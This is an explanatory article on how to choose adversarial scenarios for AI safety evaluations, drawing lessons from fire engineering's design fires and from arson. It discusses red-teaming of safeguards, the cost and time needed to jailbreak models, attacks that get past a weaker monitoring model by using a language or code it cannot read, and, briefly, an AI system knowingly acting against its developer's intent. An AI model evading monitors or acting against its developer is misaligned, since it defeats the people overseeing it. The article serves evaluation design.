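# How to choose the adversarial scenarios that an AI safety evaluation must be required to pass

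## What is a required scenario, and why does the choice decide the verdict?

An AI safety evaluation is a test of an AI system that helps people decide whether it is safe to release or keep using. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) define an evaluation more broadly, as assessing a system's output in a specific context and under specific constraints, usually for a specific purpose. The purpose of a safety evaluation is normally to inform a decision, such as whether a company can release a model or whether a government should restrict access to one.

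An evaluator can't test everything a user might type into a chatbot. Someone who wants to misuse it can rephrase a request endlessly, split it into harmless-looking pieces or hide it in a code. So somebody has to choose what to try before the test begins. A required scenario is a described attack or accident that rules require a system to withstand before anyone approves it. All the required scenarios for a system make up its scenario set. Fire engineers and nuclear security regulators have drawn up such sets for decades, and critics have accused them of picking scenarios that the tested party could already pass.

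### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

A capability test shows whether a model can help with something harmful. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives an example from biology, the VCT, a set of 322 questions from virologists with doctorates that test the know-how needed for laboratory work with viruses. Other capability tests are trials in which one group of people works with the model and a control group works without it. The difference in performance is evidence of what the model adds.

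A high score on such a test means that the model has something an attacker could use. The attacker may not be able to get it out, because developers add safeguards, which are measures to prevent people from misusing or stealing an AI system. Developers filter inputs and outputs, monitor conversations, ban accounts, check identities, and train models to refuse harmful requests. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), sorts the measures against misuse into those that keep attackers from reaching the system, those that keep attackers who have reached it from getting harmful behaviour out of it, and those that keep the other measures working over time.

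To test safeguards, a developer or an outside body sets a red team on them. A red team consists of people or programs that play the attacker. A trick that gets a model past its safeguards is a jailbreak, and a jailbreak that works across a wide range of harmful requests is a universal jailbreak. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, put the division of labour neatly: capability tests assess whether safeguards are necessary, and red teaming assesses whether they are sufficient. (Evaluators also use expert red teams to draw out a model's capabilities, so the phrase "red teaming" on its own does not settle which test somebody ran.)

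Confusing the two leads to wrong conclusions. If a model refuses half of the virology questions, its score drops, and a reader may mistake the refusals for missing knowledge. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, therefore asks developers to state which safeguards were active during a test, whether anyone tried to get round them, and how rigorous those attempts were, for instance how much time went into finding jailbreaks. The rigour of the attempts matters most here, because a report that the red team found no jailbreak means little unless the reader knows how long the team looked.

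### The four parts of a scenario

A required scenario that involves an attacker has to answer four questions:

- Who attacks?
- What do they want?
- What do they have, in access, skill, tools, money and time?
- What result counts as a pass?

The first and third answers together set the threat level, which is the assumed strength of the attacker. The fourth answer is the pass criterion, the measured result that counts as withstanding the scenario.

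*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) fills in all four for a hypothetical case. The attacker is a novice acting alone, with little or no experience in the relevant field, who wants to cause large-scale harm by one route that experts have picked out in advance. The novice has less than $30,000, spends more than two weeks on the attempt, and reaches the AI assistant through the developer's ordinary service. The assistant passes if it adds less than a set amount of expected harm.

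The developer uses a red team to estimate that last number in several steps. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. Each red teamer tries to get them answered, and the developer grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). The developer then plots a curve for each red teamer, showing how many requests they got answered against the hours they spent evading safeguards. Combining these curves with an estimate of how much time novices would be willing to spend gives the number of attempts that would still succeed. Much of this rests on expert judgement, especially the estimate of novices' time, but a reader who disagrees can see which number to dispute.

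Most rules for AI systems start out far vaguer. A usage policy may forbid malicious cyberattacks, and a developer can turn that into a requirement that safeguards prevent such attacks, as AISI recommends. This requirement specifies only what the attacker wants. AISI advises the developer to also state which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.

The answers also depend on one another. Gekker and colleagues describe an imaginary official who must decide whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers to attack critical infrastructure. The official worries only about insiders, attackers who already work at the site. The test can therefore leave out scouting the target from outside, which insiders don't need help with, and programming, which they can already do. Insiders may lack the ability to move from one machine to the next inside the network without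 setting off alarms, so the evaluator measures that. If the official had chosen outsiders instead, the test would have needed to cover scouting.

### One system, two verdicts

Suppose a skilled red team needs 20 hours to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. The same chatbot will pass an evaluation that gives the team 10 hours and fail one that gives it 40.

Let *T* be the time that a given attacker needs and *B* the time that the scenario allows. The system passes if *T* > *B*. *T* is a fact about the system and the attacker, which a test can try to measure, but whoever writes the scenario chooses *B*.

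Time is the easiest part of a scenario to see, but the verdict also depends on the attacker's skill and the definition of "defeat". A beginner might need 200 hours to defeat the same chatbot, so it would pass the 40-hour test if the scenario assumed beginners. The skilled person might get one harmful answer after 2 hours but need the full 20 to find a method that works on nearly every request. The chatbot would then fail even the 10-hour test if the pass criterion were "no harmful answer at all".

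The choice of scenario matters just as much with real measurements. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that got the earlier model to answer requests about biological misuse. The later model took over 7 hours and required a newly invented attack. Both models would pass a scenario that gave the expert five minutes, only the later model would pass one that gave an hour, and both would presumably fail one that gave a working week. The roughly fortyfold increase in time is a real improvement, but it doesn't determine how much time a required scenario should allow. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says that evaluators need thresholds on measured safeguard strength, tied to a level of risk, before a test can support an open decision about release. It offers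 the novice scenario above as one way to get them.

The attacker's budget affects the verdict in the same way as the attacker's hours. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the costs differed by more than a hundredfold, and two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. On that evidence, both would pass a scenario in which the attacker can spend $10,000 on the jailbreak. The test doesn't establish whether they would pass if the attacker could spend $25,000 on it, which is still within the novice's budget in Clymer and colleagues' case.

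When nobody has agreed on the pass criterion beforehand, the same evidence can count as a pass or a fail, as a dispute in June 2026 showed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that testers, including government ones, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the government had acted on a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting the model to find some software flaws. Fable 5 had passed if the criterion was "no universal jailbreak within the hours tested", but it had failed if the criterion was "no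 jailbreak", which Anthropic argued every other model on the market would fail as well.

That is the company's account, and the dispute may not have been only about the criterion. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports a senior official's view that Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns brought on the controls. After a Commerce Department review, the administration lifted the restrictions on June 30, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more innocent requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and that governments have no agreed standard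 for when to act. Gekker and colleagues had warned about this sort of argument a year earlier. They want experts to settle thresholds while designing an evaluation, because a disagreement at that stage does far less damage than one over a finished result.

### Why an attacker is not an accident

Someone choosing accident scenarios can start with records. Fire services log where fires start and what burns, and logs from many buildings over many years give rough frequencies. A scenario set that covers the common and the severe cases then covers most of the risk, and the cases left out stay about as rare as before.

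This reasoning fails when there is an attacker. Suppose a system can fail in ten ways, its designers have tested and fixed nine of them, and the tenth accounts for 1% of past accidents (illustrative numbers again). The fixes prevent 99% of harmful accidents, but an attacker who learns about the tenth way will use it every time. The remaining danger from accidents is the sum of the probabilities of all the failures left unfixed, while the danger from attackers depends on which of those failures is easiest to exploit, however rarely it used to happen.

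AISI's testing supports this. Its experts have found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, and AISI reports that defences are very uneven. Developers have focused mostly on preventing biological misuse, and jailbreaks for other kinds of harmful request are often much easier to find. Some attacks also get past a weaker monitoring model by using a language or code that the main model can interpret but the monitor cannot. A list of scenarios drawn from logs of ordinary users' mistakes would not include this kind of attack.

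Attack frequencies are also hard to predict from past data because they depend on the defence. A stronger safeguard may make a novice give up or switch to another model, whereas a stronger sprinkler system does not make an electrical fault less likely. Clymer and colleagues base their whole risk estimate on this deterrent effect. Attacks can also become more common when a jailbreak appears online, because people who could never have invented it can then use it.

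Shah and colleagues draw the same line when they sort the dangers of advanced AI. They expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to cut the risk drastically when there is no adversary, for example if an AI system running a power grid overloads a line that it did not know needed maintenance. If the user is the adversary, they treat their own staff's failure to misuse the model as weak evidence of safety, since a real attacker may put in much more effort. They add a case in which the AI system itself knowingly acts against its developer's intent, which fits neither of the older fields well.

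### What fire and nuclear security can teach, and where they differ

Fire engineers test a building design against design fires, which are fires described in numbers. Nuclear regulators write a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a site must withstand. Both professions have had to reduce a vast range of bad events to a short list, defend that list to the people who pay for the protection, and deal with the consequences when something worse happened. Nuclear security is the closer match for AI misuse because it deals with deliberate attackers and has few past attacks to count, whereas fire engineering deals mostly with accidents and has records of them.

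The comparison is weakest on speed. Buildings and the way they burn change slowly, but AI developers replace their models within months, and attackers' tools improve along with them. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks AI systems could complete unaided doubled about every eight months between 2023 and 2025. A threat level can therefore go out of date while its wording stays the same. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. At that time the jailbreak would have counted as serious, because no other tool could find the flaw. Today it scores zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

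Attacks on AI systems also spread more easily than attacks on buildings. Someone who discovers a weak fence at one power plant still has to go there with people and equipment, and the next plant has a different fence. A working jailbreak is a piece of text that anyone with an account can paste into the same model a minute later. But the developer can sometimes fix the weakness for all users within days, and a plant operator cannot replace physical barriers that quickly.

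## How do fire engineers choose the fires a building must withstand?

Most building designers don't have to choose a fire, because they follow standard rules that set, for example, how wide a staircase must be and how many minutes a wall must hold back flames. A designer who wants to depart from those rules, perhaps to join several floors in one open atrium, can try to show by calculation that the building would still protect people. Engineers call this performance-based design. The engineer chooses one or more fires, called design fires, and tests the design against them on paper or by computer.

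Robbins, Gwynne and Kuligowski (2012), in *Proposed General Approach to Fire-Safety Scenarios*, objected that engineers had no standard method for making this choice across all aspects of fire safety. The resulting buildings could be unsafe, or safe but needlessly expensive. Their own procedure, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as Technical Note 1743, has eight steps:

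1. Describe the building, the people in it and its fire protection.
2. Decide what the protection is for (saving lives, say, or keeping a hospital running) and what measured result counts as success.
3. List the possible fires that bear on those aims.
4. Group similar fires into clusters.
5. Rank the clusters.
6. Select the highest-ranked ones.
7. Write down the selected fires, the rejected ones and the reasons.
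8. Turn the selected fires into numbers for a model.

The pass criterion comes second, before anyone has listed a fire. Gekker and colleagues want the same order for AI evaluations.

Robbins and colleagues built on a 2006 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO now covers scenario selection in *Fire safety engineering* (2024) and design fires in *Fire safety engineering* (2026).

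### From every possible fire to a short list

An engineer can list the possible fires by drawing an event tree, which starts with an ignition and forks wherever events could go more than one way. Suppose a fire starts in a hotel storeroom. A guest may notice it, a smoke detector may go off, or neither may happen. The sprinklers may work or fail, the storeroom door may be open or shut, and it may be day or night. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible scenarios for one ignition in one room, and fifty such rooms would give 1,200.

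The forks come from incident statistics, evacuation drills, test data and a room-by-room review of the plans. Robbins and colleagues also want engineers to consider fire protection that fails and people who respond badly, such as poorly trained staff, but they don't expect engineers to think of every possibility.

Engineers keep the list of fires manageable by clustering those with similar effects. A fire in a third-floor bedroom and one in an identical bedroom on the fourth floor may have the same effect in the model, so one can represent both. When the fires in a cluster differ in severity, a cautious engineer keeps the one that bounds the cluster, meaning that a building that withstands it will also withstand the others. The Society of Fire Protection Engineers' guide to performance-based design describes this narrowing as filtering possible fires down to design fires.

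The bounding fire is not always the largest, so an engineer who kept only the largest could test the building against an easier one. Smoke that spills out from under a low ceiling can draw in a lot of air as it rises, so a modest fire beside an atrium may fill it with smoke sooner than a larger one on the atrium floor.

Engineers rank each cluster of fires by combining its likelihood with its consequences, and the order depends on their aim. A night fire in an empty office matters little for saving lives but may rank first for protecting property.

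Selecting the fires is the step where an engineer could most easily favour ones that the design already survives, so Robbins and colleagues limit the reasons for dropping a fire. An engineer may not drop a fire that adds substantially to the risk because it makes a particular sprinkler system look bad or, at this stage, because only a very expensive design would withstand it. The owner and the other parties may still decide to accept that risk, but they should do so openly and after a fuller analysis. An engineer may drop a fire if no design choice could reduce the harm, such as harm to someone right beside the point of ignition, or to someone too drunk to escape from a building where nobody would expect drunk people.

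Engineers also need to consider rare fires as a group. Suppose an engineer rejects 40 severe fires because each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening a year. The chance that at least one of them happens is about 1 in 250 a year, or nearly one in five over 50 years. Robbins and colleagues therefore prefer merging similar fires to deleting them. If the designer later changes the building, Robbins and colleagues want the engineer to start again from the first step, because the change may have made a rejected fire important.

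### Deterministic and probabilistic selection

Robbins and colleagues wrote their procedure for deterministic assessments, in which the engineer assumes that each selected fire happens and checks whether the building meets the criterion. The engineer considers likelihood only when selecting the fires.

In a probabilistic assessment the engineer keeps the likelihoods to the end. If scenario *i* has a yearly probability *pᵢ* and would cause harm *cᵢ*, the total risk is

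*R* = *p₁c₁* + *p₂c₂* + *p₃c₃* + …

and the design passes if *R* is low enough. An engineer can also use the sum only for selection, adding fires to the list until they cover most of *R*.

In a made-up example, one fire happens about once in 100 years and would injure two people, which averages 0.02 injuries a year. Another happens about once in 2,000 years and would injure 60, which averages 0.03. A list of the most common fires would leave out the second, even though it carries more risk.

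The probabilistic method is better in principle. The Australian Building Codes Board, which writes Australia's building code, describes a comprehensive probabilistic assessment as the ideal in its *Fire Safety Verification Method Standard 2022* (2022). But the Board did not supply the risk tools or data for one, and settled on a simple deterministic test with some extra checks. This is understandable, since records are scarcest for the rare, severe fires whose probabilities matter most. However, the test does not estimate the risk that remains in a building that passes.

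### Two lists fixed by rule

Some codes take much of the selection away from the engineer. In the United States, NFPA 101, the Life Safety Code of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), has a performance-based option with eight required scenarios. Australia's method has twelve. Seven of the American scenarios have a rough counterpart in Australia:

| NFPA 101 | Australia |
|---|---|
| A typical fire for the building's use | – |
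| An ultrafast fire in the main escape route, with interior doors open | A fire blocks an escape route |
| A fire in a normally empty room that endangers many people elsewhere | The same |
| A fire hidden in a wall or ceiling space beside a large occupied room | A fire in a concealed space |
| A slow fire, shielded from the protection systems, near many people | A smouldering fire near a sleeping area |
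| The most severe fire from the largest fuel load in normal use | A "challenging fire", the credible worst case in an occupied space |
| A fire outside the building | Fire spread to and from a neighbouring building |
| An ordinary fire with each protection system disabled in turn | A robustness check |
| – | Fire climbing the outside wall |
| – | Fire spread along interior surfaces |
| – | Fire brigade operations |
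| – | Unexpected catastrophic failure of the structure |
| – | Collapse or barrier failure that endangers other property |

The American list is mostly about where a fire starts and how soon anyone notices it. Designers must consider, for example, a fire that nobody sees and one that blocks the obvious way out. Australian designers must consider these fires too, along with what happens later: whether flames climb the cladding, whether firefighters can finish their search, and whether the building collapses onto neighbouring buildings. NFPA regulates those later matters elsewhere in its codes, so the longer list does not by itself make Australian buildings safer.

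Fixed lists stop a designer from leaving out an awkward type of fire, but they don't fully specify each fire. Bukowski (2006), in *Determining Design Fires for Design-level and Extreme Events*, notes that NFPA describes its scenarios in generic terms. Someone still has to translate "an ultrafast fire in the main escape route" into a rate of heat and smoke production for a particular corridor. In Australia, the designer must draw up a written brief with the client, the architect, the fire service, the approving authority and others before the analysis starts. If they can't agree, the designer must record the dissent and carry it through to the approval decision.

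The lists change slowly. NFPA's 2024 edition keeps the performance-based option, according to UCSD Extended Studies' *MAE-40039 Study Guide*. Florida will apply that edition from December 31, 2026, with the amendments in the Florida Department of Financial Services' *Florida Fire Prevention Code 9th Edition* (2026). New Zealand's scenarios are similar to Australia's. *Get to know C/VM2 Second edition* (2025), from MBIE, the ministry in charge of New Zealand's building rules, says last year's new edition was reorganised without changing the required performance.

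The twelve Australian scenarios above come from the 2022 standard. Australia published a newer building code in May 2026, which Victoria and Tasmania adopted at once and New South Wales and Queensland will adopt in May 2027, according to The ARC Agency's *NCC 2025 Is Live. What It Means for the Products You Specify* (2026). Under the new code, designers will no longer be able to rely on expert judgement to show that an unconventional solution complies for certain building elements and materials, according to *Changes to NCC 2025 Assessment Methods for Performance Solutions* by the industry body HIA.

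### How fast the fire grows

Engineers describe the early growth of a flaming fire with a simple formula:

*Q* = *αt*²

*Q* is the rate of heat release in kilowatts, *t* is the time in seconds and *α* is a coefficient for how fast the fire grows. Bukowski reports that Heskestad and Delichatsios observed this pattern in the 1970s, and that engineers first used it to design detection systems.

The standard coefficients are 0.01172 for a medium fire, 0.0469 for a fast one and 0.1876 for an ultrafast one. Rearranging the formula gives the time a fire takes to reach a given size, *t* = √(*Q*/*α*). A medium fire reaches 1,000 kW, the output of a thousand small electric heaters, in √(1,000/0.01172) ≈ 292 seconds. A fast fire takes 146 seconds and an ultrafast fire 73, because each coefficient is four times the one before, which halves the time.

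The formula applies only while the fire is growing. At some point the fire runs short of air or fuel, or sprinklers hold it back. *Sample design fire scenario*, from Consulting-Specifying Engineer, describes an atrium where the engineer expected sprinklers to limit a fire under a low ceiling to less than 0.79 megawatts, and rounded up to 1 megawatt for caution. The size of that design fire therefore depends on the sprinklers working.

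### Whether people get out in time

The usual pass criterion for saving lives compares two times. The available safe escape time (ASET) runs from ignition until conditions become too dangerous. The required safe escape time (RSET) runs from ignition until people have got out, so it includes the time to detect the fire, raise the alarm, react and walk to safety. The building passes if

ASET > RSET

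Australian designers measure conditions two metres above the floor. The time available for escape usually ends when smoke cuts visibility below 10 metres (5 metres in small rooms or close to an exit), but it ends sooner if a person's accumulated exposure to heat passes a set limit first.

In this example with invented numbers, a fire starts in a storeroom that opens onto a hall with 200 people in it. The alarm sounds when the fire reaches 100 kW, and people take 30 seconds to react. The hall has two doors that each let one person through per second, so emptying it takes another 100 seconds. For a medium fire, the alarm sounds after √(100/0.01172) ≈ 92 seconds, and the required time is 92 + 30 + 100 = 222 seconds.

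To calculate the available time, suppose that in a computer model, smoke in the hall reaches the visibility limit once the fire has released a total of 100 megajoules of heat. The amount of smoke depends roughly on how much has burned, so total heat is a reasonable proxy for it. Adding up *Q* over time gives *αt*³/3. Setting that equal to 100,000 kilojoules and solving for *t* gives an available time of about 295 seconds for the medium fire.

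| | Medium | Fast | Ultrafast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 92 s | 46 s | 23 s |
| Last person leaves (RSET) | 222 s | 176 s | 153 s |
| Smoke reaches the limit (ASET) | 295 s | 186 s | 117 s |
| Margin | 73 s | 10 s | –36 s |
| Verdict | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The hall passes or fails depending on which fire someone chose, just as the chatbot that took 20 hours to jailbreak passed or failed depending on the hours allowed. The faster fires leave less time to escape, but they also set off the alarm sooner, which makes up for some of the lost time. A fire that smoulders for an hour without triggering anything could be more dangerous to people asleep nearby, so both lists include a slow fire as well as a severe one.

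### When a protection system fails

In many of the Australian scenarios, including the challenging fire, the designer assumes that the building's fire protection works as intended. For the robustness check, the designer runs the challenging fire again with each key fire safety system out of action in turn. The designer and the other parties agree beforehand which systems count as key.

Suppose the alarm in the hall fails and people notice the fire only when it reaches 500 kW. The medium fire takes 207 seconds to reach that size, so the last person leaves after 337 seconds, 42 seconds too late. The hall, which had passed with more than a minute to spare, now fails even with the medium fire, and the designer has to change something. A second, independent alarm might be enough.

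The check has exceptions. If a system is unlikely to fail and a backup would be impractical, the Australian Building Codes Board allows a designer to accept some exposure of people to dangerous conditions, judged against an ordinary building. NFPA 101 lets the approving authority excuse a system from the check if the authority finds both the system's reliability and the building's performance without it acceptable.

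A more serious limit is that the check disables only one system at a time. Bukowski observes that several things go wrong together in any major fire, because a growing fire usually meets many obstacles and one of them normally stops it. With six protection systems, there are six single failures to test but 15 possible pairs of failures, and in some pairs a single cause, such as a power cut, can produce both. In the Australian method's scenario on structural stability and other property, the designer should consider sprinklers that fail, a fire brigade that arrives late and structural protection that gives way early, both singly and together, and assign probabilities to them. The escape calculation has no such requirement.

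### How severe the fire should be

The growth rate determines how quickly a fire becomes dangerous. The fuel load, which is the amount of combustible material in the room, largely determines how long it can then burn. Surveyors have measured fuel loads by visiting buildings and estimating the weight of what would burn, and engineers express the result as energy per square metre of floor.

Designing for the average fuel load would mean designing for too small a fire in about half of all buildings. Engineering guides therefore recommend the 90% or 95% fractile, the value that 90 or 95 out of 100 surveyed spaces do not exceed. In figures Bukowski collects from the *International Fire Engineering Guidelines*, offices average 420 megajoules per square metre, and their 95% fractile is 760. For shops the figures are 600 and 1,300, and for hospitals 230 and 520. Homes vary less, with an average of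 780 and a 95% fractile of 970. Multiplying every average by the same safety factor would therefore give a value too large for some types of building and too small for others.

A formula that Bukowski takes from the fire researchers Law and Thomas shows what the choice does to a design. It estimates how many minutes of fire resistance a structure needs to survive if everything in the room burns:

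*T* = *KL* / √(*A*w*A*t)

*L* is the fuel in kilograms of wood equivalent (18 megajoules each), *A*w is the area of the openings, *A*t is the area of the other surfaces that absorb heat, and *K* is about 1.3. An office of 10 by 10 metres, 3 metres high, with 20 square metres of windows has an *A*t of 300 square metres. Its structure needs about 39 minutes of fire resistance with the average fuel load and about 71 minutes with the 95% fractile, so a structure that resists fire for an hour would pass only with the average load.

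These figures are less precise than they look. *K* can range from 0.7 to 1.5, and at the bottom of that range even the 95% fractile requires only 38 minutes. The surveys also disagree. For offices, the highest value in the older American surveys is 1,366 megajoules per square metre and a Swiss survey gives a 90% fractile of 1,320, both far above 760. For shops, the Swiss figure is 660, about half the 1,300 in the guidelines. Bukowski considers the data reasonably consistent for surveys spread over nearly half a century, but a designer who could choose among them could change the severity of the fire as much as by switching from the fractile to the average.

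### The reference building

Australia's building code contains no numerical target for fire safety, so the Australian Building Codes Board instead requires a new design to be at least as safe as one that follows the ordinary rules. The designer works out what a comparable building would look like under those rules, called the reference building, and tests both designs against the scenarios.

Suppose the ordinary rules would have required three doors in the hall instead of two. With three doors, people need about 143 seconds to escape the fast fire and have 43 seconds to spare, compared with only 10 in the two-door design. The two-door design meets the escape-time criterion but is less safe than the reference building, so the designer would have to make up the difference, perhaps with sprinklers in the storeroom.

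If the computer model makes smoke spread too slowly, it does so in both buildings, so much of the error cancels out in the comparison. The designer also doesn't have to say how many deaths are acceptable. The weakness is that the reference building passes by definition. The Board argues that the ordinary rules reflect what society expects and that regular updates keep them in line with technical advances and experience. But if the rules have overlooked a danger, the new design can have the same flaw and still count as safe enough.

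### Why a scenario can be too severe

Requiring every building to withstand the ultrafast fire could divert money from better protection. The hall would need four doors, since with three the last person would leave about three seconds too late. If the storeroom holds only a few wooden chairs, the owner has paid for two extra doors to guard against a fire that is very unlikely to happen there. The same money might have bought sprinklers, which would help in every other fire too.

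Engineers therefore accept that some events lie outside the design. Bukowski separates design-level events, in which a building should meet its safety objectives, from extreme events, in which nobody expects it to. In his example, designers in some coastal areas must allow for hurricane winds well above 100 miles an hour, but public policy has long treated tornadoes as too extreme to design for. He still wants regulators to study extreme events, so that they can judge whether society will accept the consequences given how unlikely the events are. A tornado studied this way is a beyond-design scenario, meaning an event that is more severe than the required ones and that engineers examine without requiring the building to pass.

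Too severe a list can also drive designers away from the method. The Australian Building Codes Board's *Fire Safety Verification Method* (2020) handbook explains that the Australian method is optional and that a designer can show compliance in other ways. If the twelve scenarios became much harder to pass than the alternatives, many designers would presumably switch, and fewer buildings would go through the robustness check.

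## What do fire engineers do about arson and other attacks?

People who write building codes mostly have accidental fires in mind. In a Lund University thesis, *Fire safety evaluation of multifunctional buildings*, Nilsson (2013) explains that code writers often base rules on past accidents and have few attacks to learn from. Attacks can also take almost any form, so protecting every building against all of them would be very expensive.

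Arson is common, though. It causes 10–15% of building fires in Sweden and 15–20% in the UK, according to *A New Method for Quantifying Fire Growth Rates* (Nilsson, Johansson and van Hees, 2014). In Swedish schools it causes more than 40% of fires. In New Zealand it causes over 15% of building fires, yet engineers typically leave it out of the design brief, according to *Characterising a Design Fire for a Deliberately Lit Fire Scenario* (Richards, 2008).

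### What an attacker changes

An arsonist can make false four assumptions that an engineer can usually make when planning for accidents: that ordinary contents burn, that one fire starts at a time, that it starts somewhere likely, and that protection fails only by chance. CFPA Europe's *Arson Document* (2026), guidance from a group of national fire protection associations, warns that arsonists may use petrol or another accelerant, light several fires, choose vulnerable spots and quiet hours, wedge fire doors open, or shut off the sprinklers.

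These choices can defeat protection that works well in accidents. A petrol fire may already be too big for the sprinklers when they open, and several fires at once may be more than they can handle. In 1998, an arson fire in Gothenburg, Sweden, started in an escape route and cut it off. Nilsson cites that fire and the 2003 arson attack on the subway in Daegu, South Korea, which both killed many people, as evidence that engineers generally don't design for arson. NFPA's list does include an ultrafast fire in the main escape route, so a required scenario can cover some attacks without describing an attacker.

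Deliberate damage can also make backups less reliable than they are in accidental fires. If two independent systems each fail in one accidental fire out of 20, both fail in about one out of 400. That estimate doesn't apply if an attacker disables both. A large enough attack can also disable both without any sabotage. The bomb that exploded at the World Trade Center in New York in 1993 broke through fire walls and knocked out both the normal and the emergency power, which disabled sprinklers and emergency lighting.

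### The Kyoto Animation fire

In July 2019 a man broke into Kyoto Animation's three-storey studio in Japan, spread petrol on the ground floor and set it alight. The fire killed 36 people, as DW reported in *Japan* (2024) when a court sentenced him to death. Experts quoted in Reuters' *Kyoto arson attack building had no sprinklers or indoor hydrants* (2019) thought the fire might have spread so fast because of the petrol, the lack of sprinklers, and a spiral staircase that funnelled it upwards.

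Four days after the fire, the city's fire department told the city council that the studio had taken the measures the fire code required, including fire drills, according to SoraNews24's *Kyoto Animation studio in arson attack found to have been in compliance* (2019). The Fiji Times reported that the building also had hanging walls to hold back smoke. Of the first 26 victims with autopsy results, 20 had burned to death. People near the petrol, at least, must have had very little time to escape.

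The studio met a code that didn't require it to withstand an attack like this one, so the fire department's finding doesn't mean its inspectors made a mistake. It's harder to know what the code should have required, since sprinklers might not have controlled that much petrol. An enclosed staircase might have slowed the smoke, and would also have helped in an accidental fire.

Japan's government responded by tightening the rules on petrol sales. Since February 2020, filling stations have had to check the identity of anyone buying petrol in a container, ask what it is for and keep a record of the sale. These checks make an attack harder to prepare, but they can't protect a building once somebody has brought petrol inside.

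### How much faster arson fires grow

Nilsson and colleagues tried to estimate how much more severe a design fire would have to be if a regulator wanted it to include arson. They studied shops and other commercial buildings in Sweden, where fire services record the room where each fire began and the first object that burned, but not how fast the fire grew. The researchers therefore gave each type of object a typical growth rate from laboratory tests. They combined these rates with records of fires between 2000 and 2011 and fitted a curve to the results, once with arson and once without. The growth rates below are values of *α*, the coefficient in the formula for a growing fire.

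| | Without arson | With arson |
|---|---|---|
| Fires in the data | 2,365 | 2,965 |
| Average growth rate | 0.011 | 0.019 |
| Rate that 95% of fires do not exceed | 0.038 | 0.069 |
| Rate that 99.5% of fires do not exceed | 0.105 | 0.219 |
| Fires no faster than the "fast" design fire | 97% | 91% |

The Swedish and New Zealand codes prescribed the "fast" design fire, with a coefficient of 0.047, for these buildings. Only 3% of accidental fires would grow faster than this, compared with 9% of all fires. Since arson accounts for a fifth of the fires in the data, the fitted curves imply that roughly a third of arson fires would grow faster than the design fire.

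To cover 97% of all fires, the regulator would have to nearly double the coefficient, to about 0.09. The two-door hall in the previous section passed the fast fire with ten seconds to spare, but it would fail this faster fire by about 14 seconds.

These figures are rough, especially for fires lit with petrol. Sofas and metal chairs both count as furniture but burn very differently, and researchers have run few tests on how accelerants change a fire's growth. Nilsson mentions one set of experiments in which about a litre of flammable liquid raised a room fire's coefficient from roughly 0.01 to 0.07. In another set, pouring up to 118 millilitres on furniture made no difference.

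The study also covers only one of the arsonist's advantages. A building designed for the 97th percentile of growth rates could still fail if someone lit two slower fires or blocked the stairs. Percentiles are also more useful against vandals than against murderers. Much arson accompanies vandalism or burglary, so a regulator can count such fires and expect roughly similar ones next year. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible will try to light a fire that the design doesn't cover.

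### Nilsson's method

Nilsson developed a method for choosing scenarios separately for each building that might attract a planned attack, such as one that combines a railway station, shops and offices. Like Robbins and colleagues, he wants engineers to set the aims and pass criteria before they list possible fires.

The engineer starts with what needs protection: people, property, the environment and the building's main functions. These functions often depend on things that an ordinary fire design ignores. A small fire in a cable room may stop the trains without threatening anyone's life. The engineer sets an objective and a measurable limit for each thing that needs protection. For example, the owner may decide that a service must not stop for more than eight hours, and the engineer may work out that the core of a data cable must therefore stay below 180°C.

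Next comes a list of everything that could break those limits, both accidents and attacks. For attacks, the engineer asks:

- Who is hostile to the building or its tenants?
- What are they able to do?
- What have they done before?
- What do they want?
- What could they get past security?

This resembles describing a threat level for an AI evaluation, but with more attention to the attacker's history. It also requires a close look at how people run the building. At a transport hub where Nilsson conducted interviews, staff planned to bring a vehicle into the building if it received a bomb threat in a place that was hard to evacuate.

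The engineer then clusters the threats and selects scenarios, much as in Robbins and colleagues' procedure. One of Nilsson's examples is an explosion in a mail room that knocks down a fire wall and breaks sprinkler pipes, so that fire spreads to the computer room next door. The engineer works through each chosen scenario in up to three versions:

- **Worst credible consequence.** No active system works. Active systems are those that must respond to a fire, such as sprinklers, alarms and doors that close when a detector senses smoke. If the computer room survives anyway, the engineer can stop, because it makes no difference whether the sprinklers break down or someone sabotages them.
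- **All active systems working.** Every system is in order when the attack begins, but the engineer still removes any that the attack would destroy or bypass. If the computer room doesn't survive this version, something has to change.
- **One active system impaired.** One system is already out of order for an unrelated reason, such as a flat battery in the sprinkler pump. The engineer repeats this version for each active system in turn.

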